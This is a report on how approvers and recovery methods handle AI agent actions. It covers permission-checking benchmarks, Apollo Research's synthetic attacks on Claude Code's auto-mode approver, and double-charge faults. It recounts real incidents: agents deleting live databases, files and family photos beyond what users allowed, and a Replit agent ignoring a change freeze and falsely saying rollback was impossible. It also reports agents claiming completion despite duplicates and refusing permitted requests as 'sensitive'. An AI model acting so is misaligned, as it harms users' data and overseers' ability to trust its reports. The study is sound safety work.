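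The approver also did badly on the 160 actions it did check. It blocked 30% of the forbidden ones and 32% of the permitted ones, so it did about as well as blocking three in ten at random. The 32% is somewhat inflated because the agent repeatedly retried blocked restarts. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no approver.

Claude Opus labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues don't think their 81% contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because their stress test focused on the boundary of what the user had permitted, while Anthropic collected mistakes from ordinary work.

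### Stating the scope

For *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the AmPermBench tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They recorded each action the agents sent for approval and the approver's decision. They then resubmitted the same actions without running them, changing one thing at a time.

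The most important change was a sentence stating the authorisation scope. For one cleanup task, it permitted deleting only files in the development area that belonged to a user called Alex and to the "auth" component, without listing the individual files. In the table, a miss is an out-of-scope action that the approver allowed.

| Product | Misses during the tasks | Misses on resubmission | Misses with scope stated | False blocks on resubmission | False blocks with scope stated |
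|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

One sentence reduced both kinds of error, whereas making an approver stricter usually reduces one and increases the other. The exact percentages are less certain, because Claude Code's approver judged the same 24 actions three times under the original requests and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. The miss rates also don't rank the products fairly, because each approver judged a different agent's actions.

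The sentence helped because it gave the approvers a rule they had lacked. Of the 143 actions outside the scope, 132 broke restrictions that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. A careful person with the same information could only have guessed at them. This weakens AmPermBench as evidence of poor judgement. Ji and colleagues say their answer key mechanically applies the limits in each request, but by Yang and colleagues' count, many of those limits were missing from the requests. Yang and colleagues counted the November actions, not the April ones, but both studies used the same tasks.

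Using a more capable model as the approver did not solve the problem. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26. Claude Code's fell from 10 to one, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused every request for a second review, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code's false blocks rose from 23 to 134 on 224 permitted actions from a separate set of tests.

Giving the models more facts did not help by itself either. Yang and colleagues tested nine models on the actions under a common procedure. The average miss rate was 58% with the usual inputs and 62% when the models also saw tool results. An approver can learn that a file belongs to a colleague and still not know whether the user minds the agent deleting it.

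Facts became useful once the models had the rule. Stating the scope cut the average miss rate to 9%, and adding tool results cut it to 2%. Tool results helped most with jobs that the agent cancelled by number. Models given the scope missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations without tool results and 4% with them, because a job number doesn't show who owns the job. Subscription number 4417 likewise doesn't show that the customer is Maple. A report of an action's effects, like those Caper produces, could supply that fact but not the rule.

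An approver can also rate an action as poorly authorised and still allow it. Codex's approver rates authorisation and risk separately. In one run with the scope stated, it gave 76 of the 84 forbidden actions a low authorisation rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible. By that reasoning, an approver could allow an unauthorised charge because a refund is available. A company that wants permission to be a firm limit has to make the approver block any action with a low authorisation rating, whatever its risk rating.

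Stating the scope helped the agents even more than the approvers. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed a forbidden action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex, and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which often left tasks unfinished for other reasons. A manager who states the limits at the start may therefore prevent more mistakes than an approver that looks for them later.

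The researchers took each sentence from the answer key instead of having people write it, so it always contained the restriction that mattered. A busy manager might leave that restriction out. An agent could get the missing limit by asking for it. In the tests without an approval gate, agents asked more questions as the target became less clear, though the rate varied from 1.7% of all runs with one model to 44.5% with another.

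Companies can also write down standing limits. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested fast models that score an action against a list of rules, such as one against permanently deleting data. Adding examples and counterexamples to one-sentence rules helped all 23 models detect a larger share of hazards and reduced false alarms for 21. With Jev 1.14, detection rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and false alarms fell from 30.6% to 4.8% of harmless actions. Beno works for Agent Approve, which sells a product of this kind, and AI models wrote and labelled the test actions. Because the rules describe kinds of action, they could stop a mass deletion but not the renewal of the wrong customer's subscription.

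### Business tasks with identical wording

In many companies, the user's request doesn't determine whether an action is allowed, because permission depends on a record. For example, an employee might ask an agent to pay an invoice to a new bank account, which company policy allows only if somebody has verified the recipient.

Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DeputyBench*, turned 142 such tasks into pairs of versions, with records that make the request permissible in only one of them. The tasks cover work such as payments, customer accounts and exports of personal data. In 140 of the pairs, the request and everything else the agent sees at the start are identical, so an agent that judges by wording alone must fail one version. To pass a pair, the agent has to complete the permitted work and do nothing forbidden in either version. DeputyBench tests the agent's own judgement, with no separate approver.

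On the 100 harder tasks, the best of 11 model configurations, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 59.8% of pairs. Gemini 4 Neon scored almost the same, at 59.3%, but the two made opposite mistakes. Astra seldom did anything forbidden, but it refused or put off 31.8% of the permitted requests. Neon completed 91.7% of the permitted work and never took a forbidden action such as a payment, but in 34.3% of the forbidden versions it opened a protected record before checking whether it was allowed to. If such reads didn't count as violations, Neon would have passed 92.7%.

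Across all the models, 78.3% of the violations in the forbidden versions were premature reads, and only 9.3% were wrong decisions by an agent that had already found the relevant evidence. These proportions depend on the choice of tasks, 42 of which restrict reading, but they still expose a gap in approvers designed for programming. Claude Code lets an agent read files without a check, but once an agent has read an employee's medical file, the file has been disclosed, even if the agent then declines to act on it.

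A short checklist removed most of these errors. In a separate set of 12 tasks with protected records, Zhao and Lin gave four models a checklist of conditions to confirm, without saying whether the conditions held. The models passed between 31% and 86% of the pairs without the checklist and between 97% and 100% with it. As with the scope sentences, somebody who knew the answer had to write the checklist. The harder tasks are also unrepresentative of ordinary office work, because the researchers used trial runs with models to decide which tasks to keep.

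A similar benchmark, *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), tests whether models use information about permission when they have it. It has 135 pairs of tasks set in a consulting firm, involving staff, finance and client files. Ten models from spring 2026 handled an average of 5.8% of pairs correctly when they weren't told who had written a document or what the user was allowed to do, and 49% when they were told both. Even then, they failed 37% of the permitted requests, and the reason they gave most often was that the data was sensitive. An approver that blocked every forbidden action would have raised the 49% only to 63%, because it couldn't have made the models do permitted work they had declined.

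These pairs also expose a limit of Claude Code's approver, which doesn't receive tool results. If an agent took the same steps and proposed the same payment in both versions of a DeputyBench task, the approver would receive identical information each time. Apart from random variation, it could only allow both payments or block both. A company could avoid this by having its software look up the recipient's verification status and pass the approver that one field, which would give an attacker much less room for planted instructions than a whole document.

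### Apollo Research's retest

Anthropic improved auto mode by giving its approver selected facts of this kind. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks, including attempts to leak data, into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the approver more context, such as whether a code repository is public or private, and explicit rules on where different kinds of data may go.

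Apollo then tested the new version of the approver, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Among those unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of the ones the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of the ones the old one had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic published these figures without a separate miss rate for the unseen attacks, but the gains on them suggest that it hadn't merely fitted the approver to the examples it received. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate in real use.

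Facts hadn't helped on AmPermBench, but they helped here, probably because the approver already had a general rule. Hardly any user wants private code on a public website, so an approver that has been told the destination is public can block the upload without working out what this user meant. Where no such rule exists, the approver still has to work out what the user authorised. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) asks what it means for a user to authorise an action at all, and how an approver can obtain informed consent during tasks that last hours or days.

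### Why the miss rates differ so much

Claude Code's approver had miss rates ranging from 7% to 81% in the five tests below. Versions and models changed between the tests, but the differences between the tests themselves were larger.

| Dangerous actions | What the approver lacked | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks on coding sessions, after improvements | Little, once it had the added context | 7% |
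| Clearly dangerous commands shown to paid testers | Little | 11% |
| Real overeager actions by employees' agents | Often, clear consent | 17% |
| Wrong targets after vague requests, November | Usually, the rule | 54% |
| Wrong targets after vague requests, April | Usually the rule, and sight of 36% of the actions | 81% |

The kind of danger matters because some actions look harmful in themselves, while others differ from a permitted action only in who owns the target. Clear instructions help because the approver can compare the action with them. The fall from 81% to 54% is weak evidence that auto mode improved between April and November, since the later figure covers only 24 actions, all of which reached the approver.

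DeputyBench's tasks are the closest to office work, because permission in them depends on customer records, consents and payment checks. But DeputyBench tests agents, while the studies that test separate approvers use programming and server tasks. A company that wants to know how an approver would handle its renewals could test the approver on paired tasks like DeputyBench's, with and without a stated scope and the relevant record.

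Until somebody publishes such a test, the best estimate depends on how the manager words the request. "Sort out the expired accounts" is vague, so the high miss rates on vague requests are the better guide. "Renew Cedar's subscription" already states the rule, so the closest evidence comes from the cases where agents cancelled jobs by number, in which the approver's success depended on seeing who owned each job.

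## Whether recovery works when something fails midway

An agent can choose the right customer, have permission to charge them, and still charge them twice. Suppose the manager approves a $1,200 renewal for Cedar. The agent sends the charge and the payment processor completes it, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. The agent sees only a timeout, which is also what it would see if the processor had never received the request. It tries again, the second charge brings Cedar's total to $2,400, and the agent tells the manager that the renewal is done.

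An approver has little reason to object to the second request, because it looks the same as the first, which was correct. Giving up after the timeout is risky too, since Cedar's subscription will lapse if the first charge never went through. A refund can offset the extra payment, but only after somebody notices it.

### Paired runs with and without a fault

Sah and colleagues designed UndoBench to measure this kind of failure. Each trial runs a task twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a lost acknowledgement. The pairing separates agents that can't do the task from agents that can do it but can't recover. Let Cᵢ be 1 if the agent completes the normal run of trial i, and Fᵢ be 1 if it completes the faulty run with no missing or duplicate effects. The recovery rate is then

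Σ CᵢFᵢ / Σ Cᵢ,

which counts only trials where the normal run succeeded.

The main study tested two small Llama models on 12 tasks, using 2,880 pairs of normal and faulty runs. The agents completed 83.54% of the normal runs. In the pairs where they completed the normal run, they completed only 46.72% of the faulty runs. With naive retry, in which software repeats a failed call up to three times, 53.33% of trials produced a duplicate effect.

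Idempotency keys raised the recovery rate only from 42.77% to 53.49%. The software attached a key to every change, but just three of the 12 services receiving the changes checked the keys. The table shows five of the tasks.

| Task | Recovered with naive retry | Recovered with keys | What the receiving service does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription renewal | 40% | 100% | Checks the key |
| Cross-border wire transfer | 65% | 100% | Checks the key |
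| Labelling a software release | 100% | 100% | Rejects a label that already exists |
| Support-contract renewal | 0% | 0% | Repeats the change |
| Urgent call to staff | 0% | 0% | Repeats the change |

All 400 trials with keys still produced duplicates on the five unprotected tasks, which included the support-contract renewal and the urgent call. A log kept on the agent's side had a recovery rate of 43.89%, little better than naive retry, because it recorded the attempt but not what the service had done.

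When the researchers added key checking to all 12 services, agents running on two commercial models recovered in 97.24% of trials, up from 33.20%, and produced no duplicates. The remaining failures came from invalid replies by the models.

The commercial models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, recovered no better than the small ones without that protection. They completed 79.20% of normal runs but recovered in only 21.48% of trials with naive retry. Because software repeats the call automatically, even a better model has little chance to check whether the first attempt worked.

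Twelve tasks are also too few to estimate an average precisely, so the gain from keys in the main study could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 24 percentage points. UndoBench measured whether agents avoid a second charge. Despite its name, it didn't test compensating actions such as refunds.

### Before, during or after the change

The right response to a fault depends on how far the service had got when the fault occurred. Sah and colleagues compared faults at three moments on four tasks, using the commercial models. They also tested a method that checks the service's public records before retrying.

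| Method | Fault before the change | Fault partway through | Fault after the change, before confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Idempotency keys | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check before retrying | 77% | 26% | 75% |

If nothing has changed yet, retrying is harmless. If the change is complete, checking before retrying can prevent a duplicate. A half-finished change is much harder to repair, because repeating the request may conflict with what the first attempt left behind.

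Checking rescued only one of the four half-finished tasks, a cloud deployment. The check showed that the new version was already running, so the agent only had to switch users over to it. In a code project, the interrupted command had left a lock file that blocked the next attempt. In file storage, the check didn't detect a partial upload, so the agent uploaded everything again. An agent may need permission to clean up as well as a way to see what went wrong.

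The strong results for checking should also be treated with caution. When Sah and colleagues tested it on all 12 tasks after a lost acknowledgement, the check couldn't determine the outcome on seven of them, so the software didn't retry. Not retrying counted as a success because the change had gone through in every test. After a real timeout, the renewal might not have happened, and not retrying would then leave Cedar without a subscription.

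### What stronger models do after a timeout

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) lets the models decide how to respond to faults. Its benchmark, LIMBO, simulates six services, including billing, email and support tickets, and injects 12 kinds of fault. The same timeout can follow a completed change or one that never happened, so an agent can't succeed by always stopping or always retrying. A ledger records every effect, and a double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

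Across nine models and 25,930 runs, results after a plain lost acknowledgement were far better than UndoBench's. The six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, produced duplicates in only 0.5% of these runs, because they usually read the service's records before retrying. Two weaker models produced duplicates in 18%. The agents completed the task in 99% of runs where the request had never gone through, so this caution rarely left work undone.

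Automatic retries explain at least part of the difference between the two benchmarks. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which appears in both, produced duplicates in 66% of its UndoBench trials with naive retry. In LIMBO, across a range of faults, it produced them in 26% of runs when it chose its own response and 49% when software retried first. Across the four models in that comparison, automatic retries reduced the share of runs with every effect happening exactly once, from 72% to 50%. Many programs retry by default, so a company should switch off automatic retries for payments that don't carry a key.

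Checking the records before retrying does not prevent a duplicate when the first request is slow but still goes through. Suppose the agent sends a charge and gives up waiting after 30 seconds. It looks for the payment, finds none and sends another. The original charge then completes, 90 seconds after it was sent. In LIMBO's test of this fault, the strongest models produced duplicates in 56% of runs. The rate was 74% when the network delivered one request twice, which gives the agent no error to react to.

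Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of slow requests. Consider a service that doesn't accept keys, and let λ be the delay before a completed change appears in its records. A recovery rule has to resend a request that never arrived, or the task will never be finished. Suppose the rule always finishes the task within time T. If the original request is still on its way and completes after a delay δ, where

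δ > T + λ,

the agent sees the same timeout and the same empty records as it would if the request had vanished. It therefore resends, and the change happens twice.

If a service guarantees that every request finishes within a known time, the agent can wait that long before checking. When slow requests always completed after 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes made the request take effect exactly once in 99% of runs. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour achieved this in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. With keys on every service, agents achieved it in 92% of runs, taking less than a minute on average.

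The next table shows how often four models produced duplicates under different key arrangements. In the ordinary version of LIMBO, only the billing service and one social network accept keys.

| What happened to the request | Few services accept keys | All accept keys | All accept keys, and software attaches them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed, but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Completed, but the service reported an error | 21% | 6% | 0% |
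| Completed after the agent stopped waiting | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| Half of a batch completed | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Delivered twice | 74% | 7% | 0% |

Agents attached keys in 98% of runs when every service accepted them. The remaining duplicates occurred when the first attempt had no key or the agent changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". When agents retried slow requests with the original key, none of the 432 retries caused a duplicate. These results support the earlier advice that the harness, not the model, should keep the key.

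Agents produced fewer duplicates when they had no records to check than when they had records that could mislead them. When a service offered no way to look up past changes, the strongest models asked a simulated human operator in 87% of runs with a completed or partly completed change, and produced duplicates in 13%. When they could consult up-to-date records, they relied on those instead and produced duplicates in 28%. However, the simulated operator always knew what had happened to the request, while a real colleague might look at the same empty payment list and draw the same wrong conclusion.

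LIMBO's instructions also made agents more careful than usual. Every task ended with a request to perform each action exactly once, which few managers would think to add. Removing that sentence from tasks given to six models raised duplicates from 12% to 22% on faults that agents could resolve by checking. The increase was much larger for the weaker models than for the strongest. None of these percentages measures how often payments go wrong in practice, because Li injected a fault into nearly every run.

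### Repairing mistakes through the screen

A timeout at least signals that something may be wrong. When an agent misreads a record on the screen, however, the software usually accepts the resulting mistake without showing an error, and the agent may build on it for dozens of steps.

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to audit subscriptions. At step 14 it skipped seven real automatic payments and invented charges instead. It saved the invented figures in a memo and, 50 steps later, put them in a draft social-media post. Correcting the post would leave the memo wrong, and the agent would still have to go back to the payment records for the true figures.

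To test recovery from mistakes, researchers collected 619 failed runs by six models on 184 long desktop tasks. They identified the decisive mistake in each run, removed unrelated earlier mistakes, and restored the computer to how it was between 0 and 25 steps after the decisive one. This produced 2,250 starting points. From each point, the model that had made the mistake continued with its own history and up to 100 more steps.

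Without a hint, GPT 5.5 finished the task correctly from 21.7% of its starting points, Claude Opus 4.8 from 23.7%, and Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, from 12.0%. None of the other three models exceeded 4.6%. No model mentioned that something was wrong in more than 37.7% of its attempts. The test excludes mistakes that the agent corrected during the original run, so these figures don't cover all mistakes. GPT 5.5 completed 85% of the tasks when it started from the beginning, so its failures were the hard cases. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both now have stronger successors.

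Hints helped the three strongest models, but most attempts still failed even with the most detailed hints. Together, the models recovered from 18% of their starting points without help, 24% when told that an earlier error existed, and 37% when told where the error was and what kind it was.

Agents often corrected the visible result but not the source of the mistake. Hu and colleagues examined 1,539 starting points where the mistake had spread from one application to another. Without a hint, agents did not return to the original application in 67% of attempts, and none of those attempts succeeded. When told where the mistake was, agents returned in 93% of attempts, but only 9% of all attempts succeeded. Weak models account for most of these cases, so the 9% probably understates what the best agents could do.

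Every model's unaided recovery rate fell to zero 25 steps after the mistake. The agents could see only their last 20 screenshots, so by then they could no longer see the screen where the mistake occurred. This plausibly explains the drop, but the evidence for the stronger models is thin. For Claude Opus 4.8, the published percentages work out to two recoveries from 11 starting points at 20 steps and none from seven at 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

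Training on examples of recovery raised the recovery rate of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B, from 0.35% to 10.33%, while further training on successful runs left it at 0.35%. Even after the recovery training, the model never recovered once 20 or more steps had passed since a mistake. A saved log of each application's original values could supply information the model can no longer see, though Hu and colleagues didn't test this.

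Agents have difficulty returning to an earlier state even immediately after a mistake. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) took successful runs on Linux and Windows computers, had the agent make a deliberate wrong move, and tested whether it would restore the earlier state. The agent passed only if the screen matched that state and the rest of the original actions completed the task from there. The second condition detects changes that a screenshot wouldn't show, such as an altered settings file.

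When allowed up to two steps on Linux, Claude Sonnet 4.6 restored the earlier state in 27% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 18%. With up to ten steps, the rates fell to 6% and 5%, probably because the agents used the extra steps to continue the task. These results show that agents seldom restore the earlier state unless asked. A low score doesn't mean that the agent failed the user, because the test gives no credit to an agent that corrects its mistake and continues by another route.

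Explicit instructions to restore a particular state raised success by an average of 17.86 percentage points across the five models tested. When another model detected errors and triggered a restoration during complete, ordinary tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose only from 70.3% to 71.8%. For EvoCUA-32B, which was poor at restoring states, the rate fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Each version was run only twice, so both changes could be due to chance.

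Bang and colleagues also found that a failed restoration can make matters worse. One agent was changing the font in a document. After the attempted restoration, a terminal window covered the screen, but the agent continued as though the font menu were still open. In a billing program, an agent making the same mistake could edit another field while trying to restore the renewal date. An agent therefore needs to check the restored page before it continues.

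### Noticing an error without removing it

A warning helps only if it leads to a repair. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, evidence against the error was usually available before the failure, but a deviation was explicitly flagged in only 31% of runs. In 34 runs there was some response, usually a retry or a new plan. None of these responses removed the faulty state completely, and four removed part of it. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem, so the same loop returned in another form.

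Restoring the agent's own state often wouldn't have helped either. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. If the plan is to renew subscription 4417 for Cedar, but 4417 belongs to Maple, an agent returned to the start of the plan will make the same mistake.

These figures rest on annotations by Anthropic's Claude, and the researchers haven't yet checked a sample against human annotators. In 59% of the 88 runs that already had human labels, the step where Claude placed the start of the error was within one step of the one people had marked as decisive. The two labels have slightly different definitions, so some disagreement is expected. The runs came from teams of agents answering questions and writing code, and 92 of the 95 changed no shared or outside system, so the study is evidence about how agents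 handle their own errors but not about whether they can reverse a charge.

Few researchers have measured that second ability. None of the 27 works with a rollback mechanism in the survey *Always-On Agents* reported how often recovery succeeded after a corruption or what resources it took. The survey doesn't cover all the research, but it included searches specifically for work on rollback. Tests like those of RAC, the compensation system described earlier, are unusual.

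### When "act, then reverse" holds

Letting the agent act first is reasonable for the renewal date. If the reply is lost, the agent can read the field, and writing the same date twice does no harm. A person or a fixed program can restore the old value from the log without asking the agent to work out what went wrong.

The approach is reasonable for the charge if the payment processor accepts idempotency keys and the harness reuses the original key and request after a timeout. If the processor doesn't accept keys, the harness should send the charge only once. After a timeout, it should hold the task until the processor confirms what happened or a known time limit has passed. A person can check what happened if they have the processor's records, but finding no charge listed a minute after the timeout doesn't prove that it failed.

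Somebody also has to look for duplicates independently of the agent. In LIMBO, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of runs with a duplicate, and in 80% they also listed nothing as uncertain. A manager who relied on those reports would therefore get some warning in about 20% of cases. With the invented costs from the earlier example, $100 for a mistake that somebody notices and $1,200 for one that nobody does, the expected cost of a duplicate is

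0.2 × $100 + 0.8 × $1,200 = $980.

If a daily comparison of payments with invoices found 95% of duplicates, the expected cost would fall to $155. The 95% is invented too, and customers would report some double charges themselves, but a cheap daily check could still reduce the cost substantially.

The refund can also fail midway. UndoBench lists a fault during a compensating action as possible, but Sah and colleagues didn't test it. In LIMBO's billing service, repeating a refund of the same payment has no further effect, so retrying after a lost reply is safe. A service that treats each refund request as new would need a key for the refund too.

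Letting an agent act first is hardest to justify when a task can stop halfway across several programs, or when the agent would have to repair its own mistake through the screen. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the best unaided agents recovered in less than a quarter of their attempts, and in UndoBench, naive retry and keys repaired none of the half-finished changes. In those cases the software should stop the agent and give a person the log. The confirmation email should not be sent until the processor's record shows exactly one payment from Cedar.

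## What real incidents show about approval and recovery

Accounts of real incidents show which safeguards people had in place and what they restored the data from when those safeguards failed. These accounts usually come from the person who lost the data. They are seldom as complete as those from researchers who inject a fault into a simulated service, because the researchers know exactly what went wrong and what the agent did next.

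### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had an agent working on a routine task in a staging environment, a test version of the company's systems. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, and used Claude Opus 4.6.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane describes an agent that ran into a mismatch between login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting provider for Crane's company. The agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed deletions. The agent's single request deleted the live database within nine seconds.

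The agent's instructions forbade irreversible commands on code history unless the user asked for them, and Crane's project had its own written safety rules. Nothing enforced either set of rules, and Railway's system ran the request without asking for confirmation. Nine seconds is too short for a supervisor to step in. In *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), Crane says he was watching from his computer and began to realise something was wrong when texts arrived about failing systems.

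Afterwards the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. An agent's own account is weak evidence of the cause, though Crane calls this one a confession. Aquino adds, more usefully, that the volume had the same name in the test and live environments.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping these businesses rebuild bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although Stripe was still billing them.

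Crane published this account about 30 hours after the deletion, before anyone knew whether the data would be recovered. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, and both he and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said it took 30 minutes once they were in contact. The outage lasted far longer, since Crane had publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion and the data was still missing when he published his account. Abdelwahab writes that the customer recovered all its data. The two sides blamed each other for much of what happened, so their agreement about the recovery is good evidence.

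Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the customer's own backups look unavailable and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, but he doesn't specify which of these Railway restored. Either way, PocketOS couldn't have recovered without Railway's help.

Crane and Railway also disagree about whether the token's permissions could have been limited. Crane writes that every Railway token had full permissions. Abdelwahab responds that narrower types existed, but that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. A token for managing live domains needs access to the live project, so even a token limited to that project might have been able to delete the project's storage. A token limited to domain changes would have prevented the deletion, and Crane asks for this kind of limit.

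Crane also suggests requiring a person to type the volume's name before deleting it. But the two volumes had the same name, so someone who shared the agent's mistaken belief could have typed it without noticing the mistake. A useful prompt would have shown that the volume belonged to the live system and which service was using it. Crane's other suggestion, sending the confirmation by text message or email, would help keep the agent from approving its own request.

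A delay would have been enough, because Crane noticed the loss almost immediately. Railway had introduced the website's 48-hour recovery period eight months earlier (*Restore Deleted Volumes*, 2025), and this incident led the company to extend it to direct requests (*Changelog #0288*, 2026).

### A comparison that emptied the database

The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) relies on one developer's Reddit post for its account of a July 2026 case. While reworking comparison pages on a personal website, the developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database and let it run commands and fix problems in the database's structure and content without manual confirmation.

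The agent ran the command "prisma migrate diff". For this kind of work, Prisma, a database toolkit, uses a disposable *shadow database*, which it empties and then rebuilds from saved instructions. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow, so Prisma emptied all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about tools. The saved instructions were out of date, so Prisma did not recreate two of the tables.

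A "diff" is a comparison, so a person approving this command might have expected it to change nothing. The only warning was the database address in one of the command's settings. An automated approver could have checked that address against a list of live systems, if such a list existed. But the simplest protection would have been to give the agent a test copy of the database, where the same mistake would have done little harm.

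The developer could recover most of the information from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild the site and refill the database. For a personal project, that meant some unplanned work. A company taking orders would also have had to find out what customers had done since the last backup.

### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the post has since been deleted. Antipov's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026) adds that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

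The developer was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer told the agent to copy the files it needed, work on the copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair tasks went well. The last was to rebuild the test copy, called the mirror. An existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror.

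The mirror contained 614 *junctions*, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted the files there. The log listed 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the mirror.

The authorisation scope was unusually clear. The agent could replace the mirror but had to leave the originals alone, so a better-worded instruction would probably not have helped. The agent did not know where the folders led, and a person or model reading the script would have needed to know this too. Running the script on a copy of the disk and counting the deletions could have revealed the problem, because 87% of them were outside the mirror. The copy would have had to include the folders the links led to, not just the mirror.

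Reversal failed because the script also damaged the project's local Git history, which programmers normally use to restore old versions. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files' contents. The developer had no current copy on another server, and InternetUA reports no recovery, only that other users suggested file-recovery programs. The agent stopped and reported the damage only after the script had finished.

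### Replit and a folder of family photos

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with an agent from the programming platform Replit. By his account on X, the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives after he had told it to make no further changes without permission. The agent then told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but he tried one and got the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the platform would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

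Lemkin's instruction was clear, but the agent could disregard it because it was only text. Software that blocked changes during the freeze would have turned the instruction into a real approval gate. The agent's false statement about the rollback could have done more lasting damage than the deletion if Lemkin had believed it. After an incident, people should check the recovery options themselves or ask the service that holds the data.

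The other case comes from outside software work. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, a blog post by a company that sells software for isolating programs, describes a man named Davidov who allowed an agent to delete temporary Office files and nothing else. The agent deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, somewhere between 15,000 and 27,000 files. It used terminal commands, which bypassed the Mac's Trash. Davidov recovered the photos because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days and that period hadn't ended.

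### A television edit with a disputed cause

*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster TV4 investigated the loss of the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige* and concluded that human error had caused the deletion, that a backup had failed, and that no AI was involved. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet had reported in October that an AI agent deleted the edit. Its unnamed sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server. TV4 at first confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about AI, as *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reported on 14 October.

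TV4's finding is better evidence than the unnamed sources because it comes from a named programme director after an investigation, though TV4 commissioned the show and isn't neutral. A server log showing which account sent the deletion could settle the matter. Nobody disputes the loss, which left the raw footage intact but forced editors to recut the season. TV4 has moved the premiere from 22 November (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*) to 2027.

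Anyone counting AI incidents from headlines could easily have included this one, because Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* mentioned the agent in the headline and TV4's finding only in the text. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The collection can show how varied such accidents are, but not how often they happen, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed safely or how many mistakes went unreported. Cyera also sells security products, including one for agents, so it benefits when the problem looks large.

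### Which approach would have reached each case

The table leaves out the television edit because an agent probably didn't cause it. The entries are judgements made with hindsight, which makes almost any mistake look easier to catch than it was.

| Case | A person approves | A second model approves | Reversal | Holding the effect back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Only if the prompt identified the live system | Probably, since nobody had requested a deletion | Worked, with the hosting company's help | Yes, with a 48-hour delay |
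| July database | Unlikely, because the command looked like a comparison | Only if it recognised the live address | Mostly possible | Yes, with a test database |
| 48,000 files | Unlikely, because the user wanted the mirror replaced | Only if it knew where the links led | No recovery reported | Yes, if the trial included the linked folders |
| Replit | Probably, since the user had forbidden changes | Probably, for the same reason | Worked | Yes, with a separate test database |
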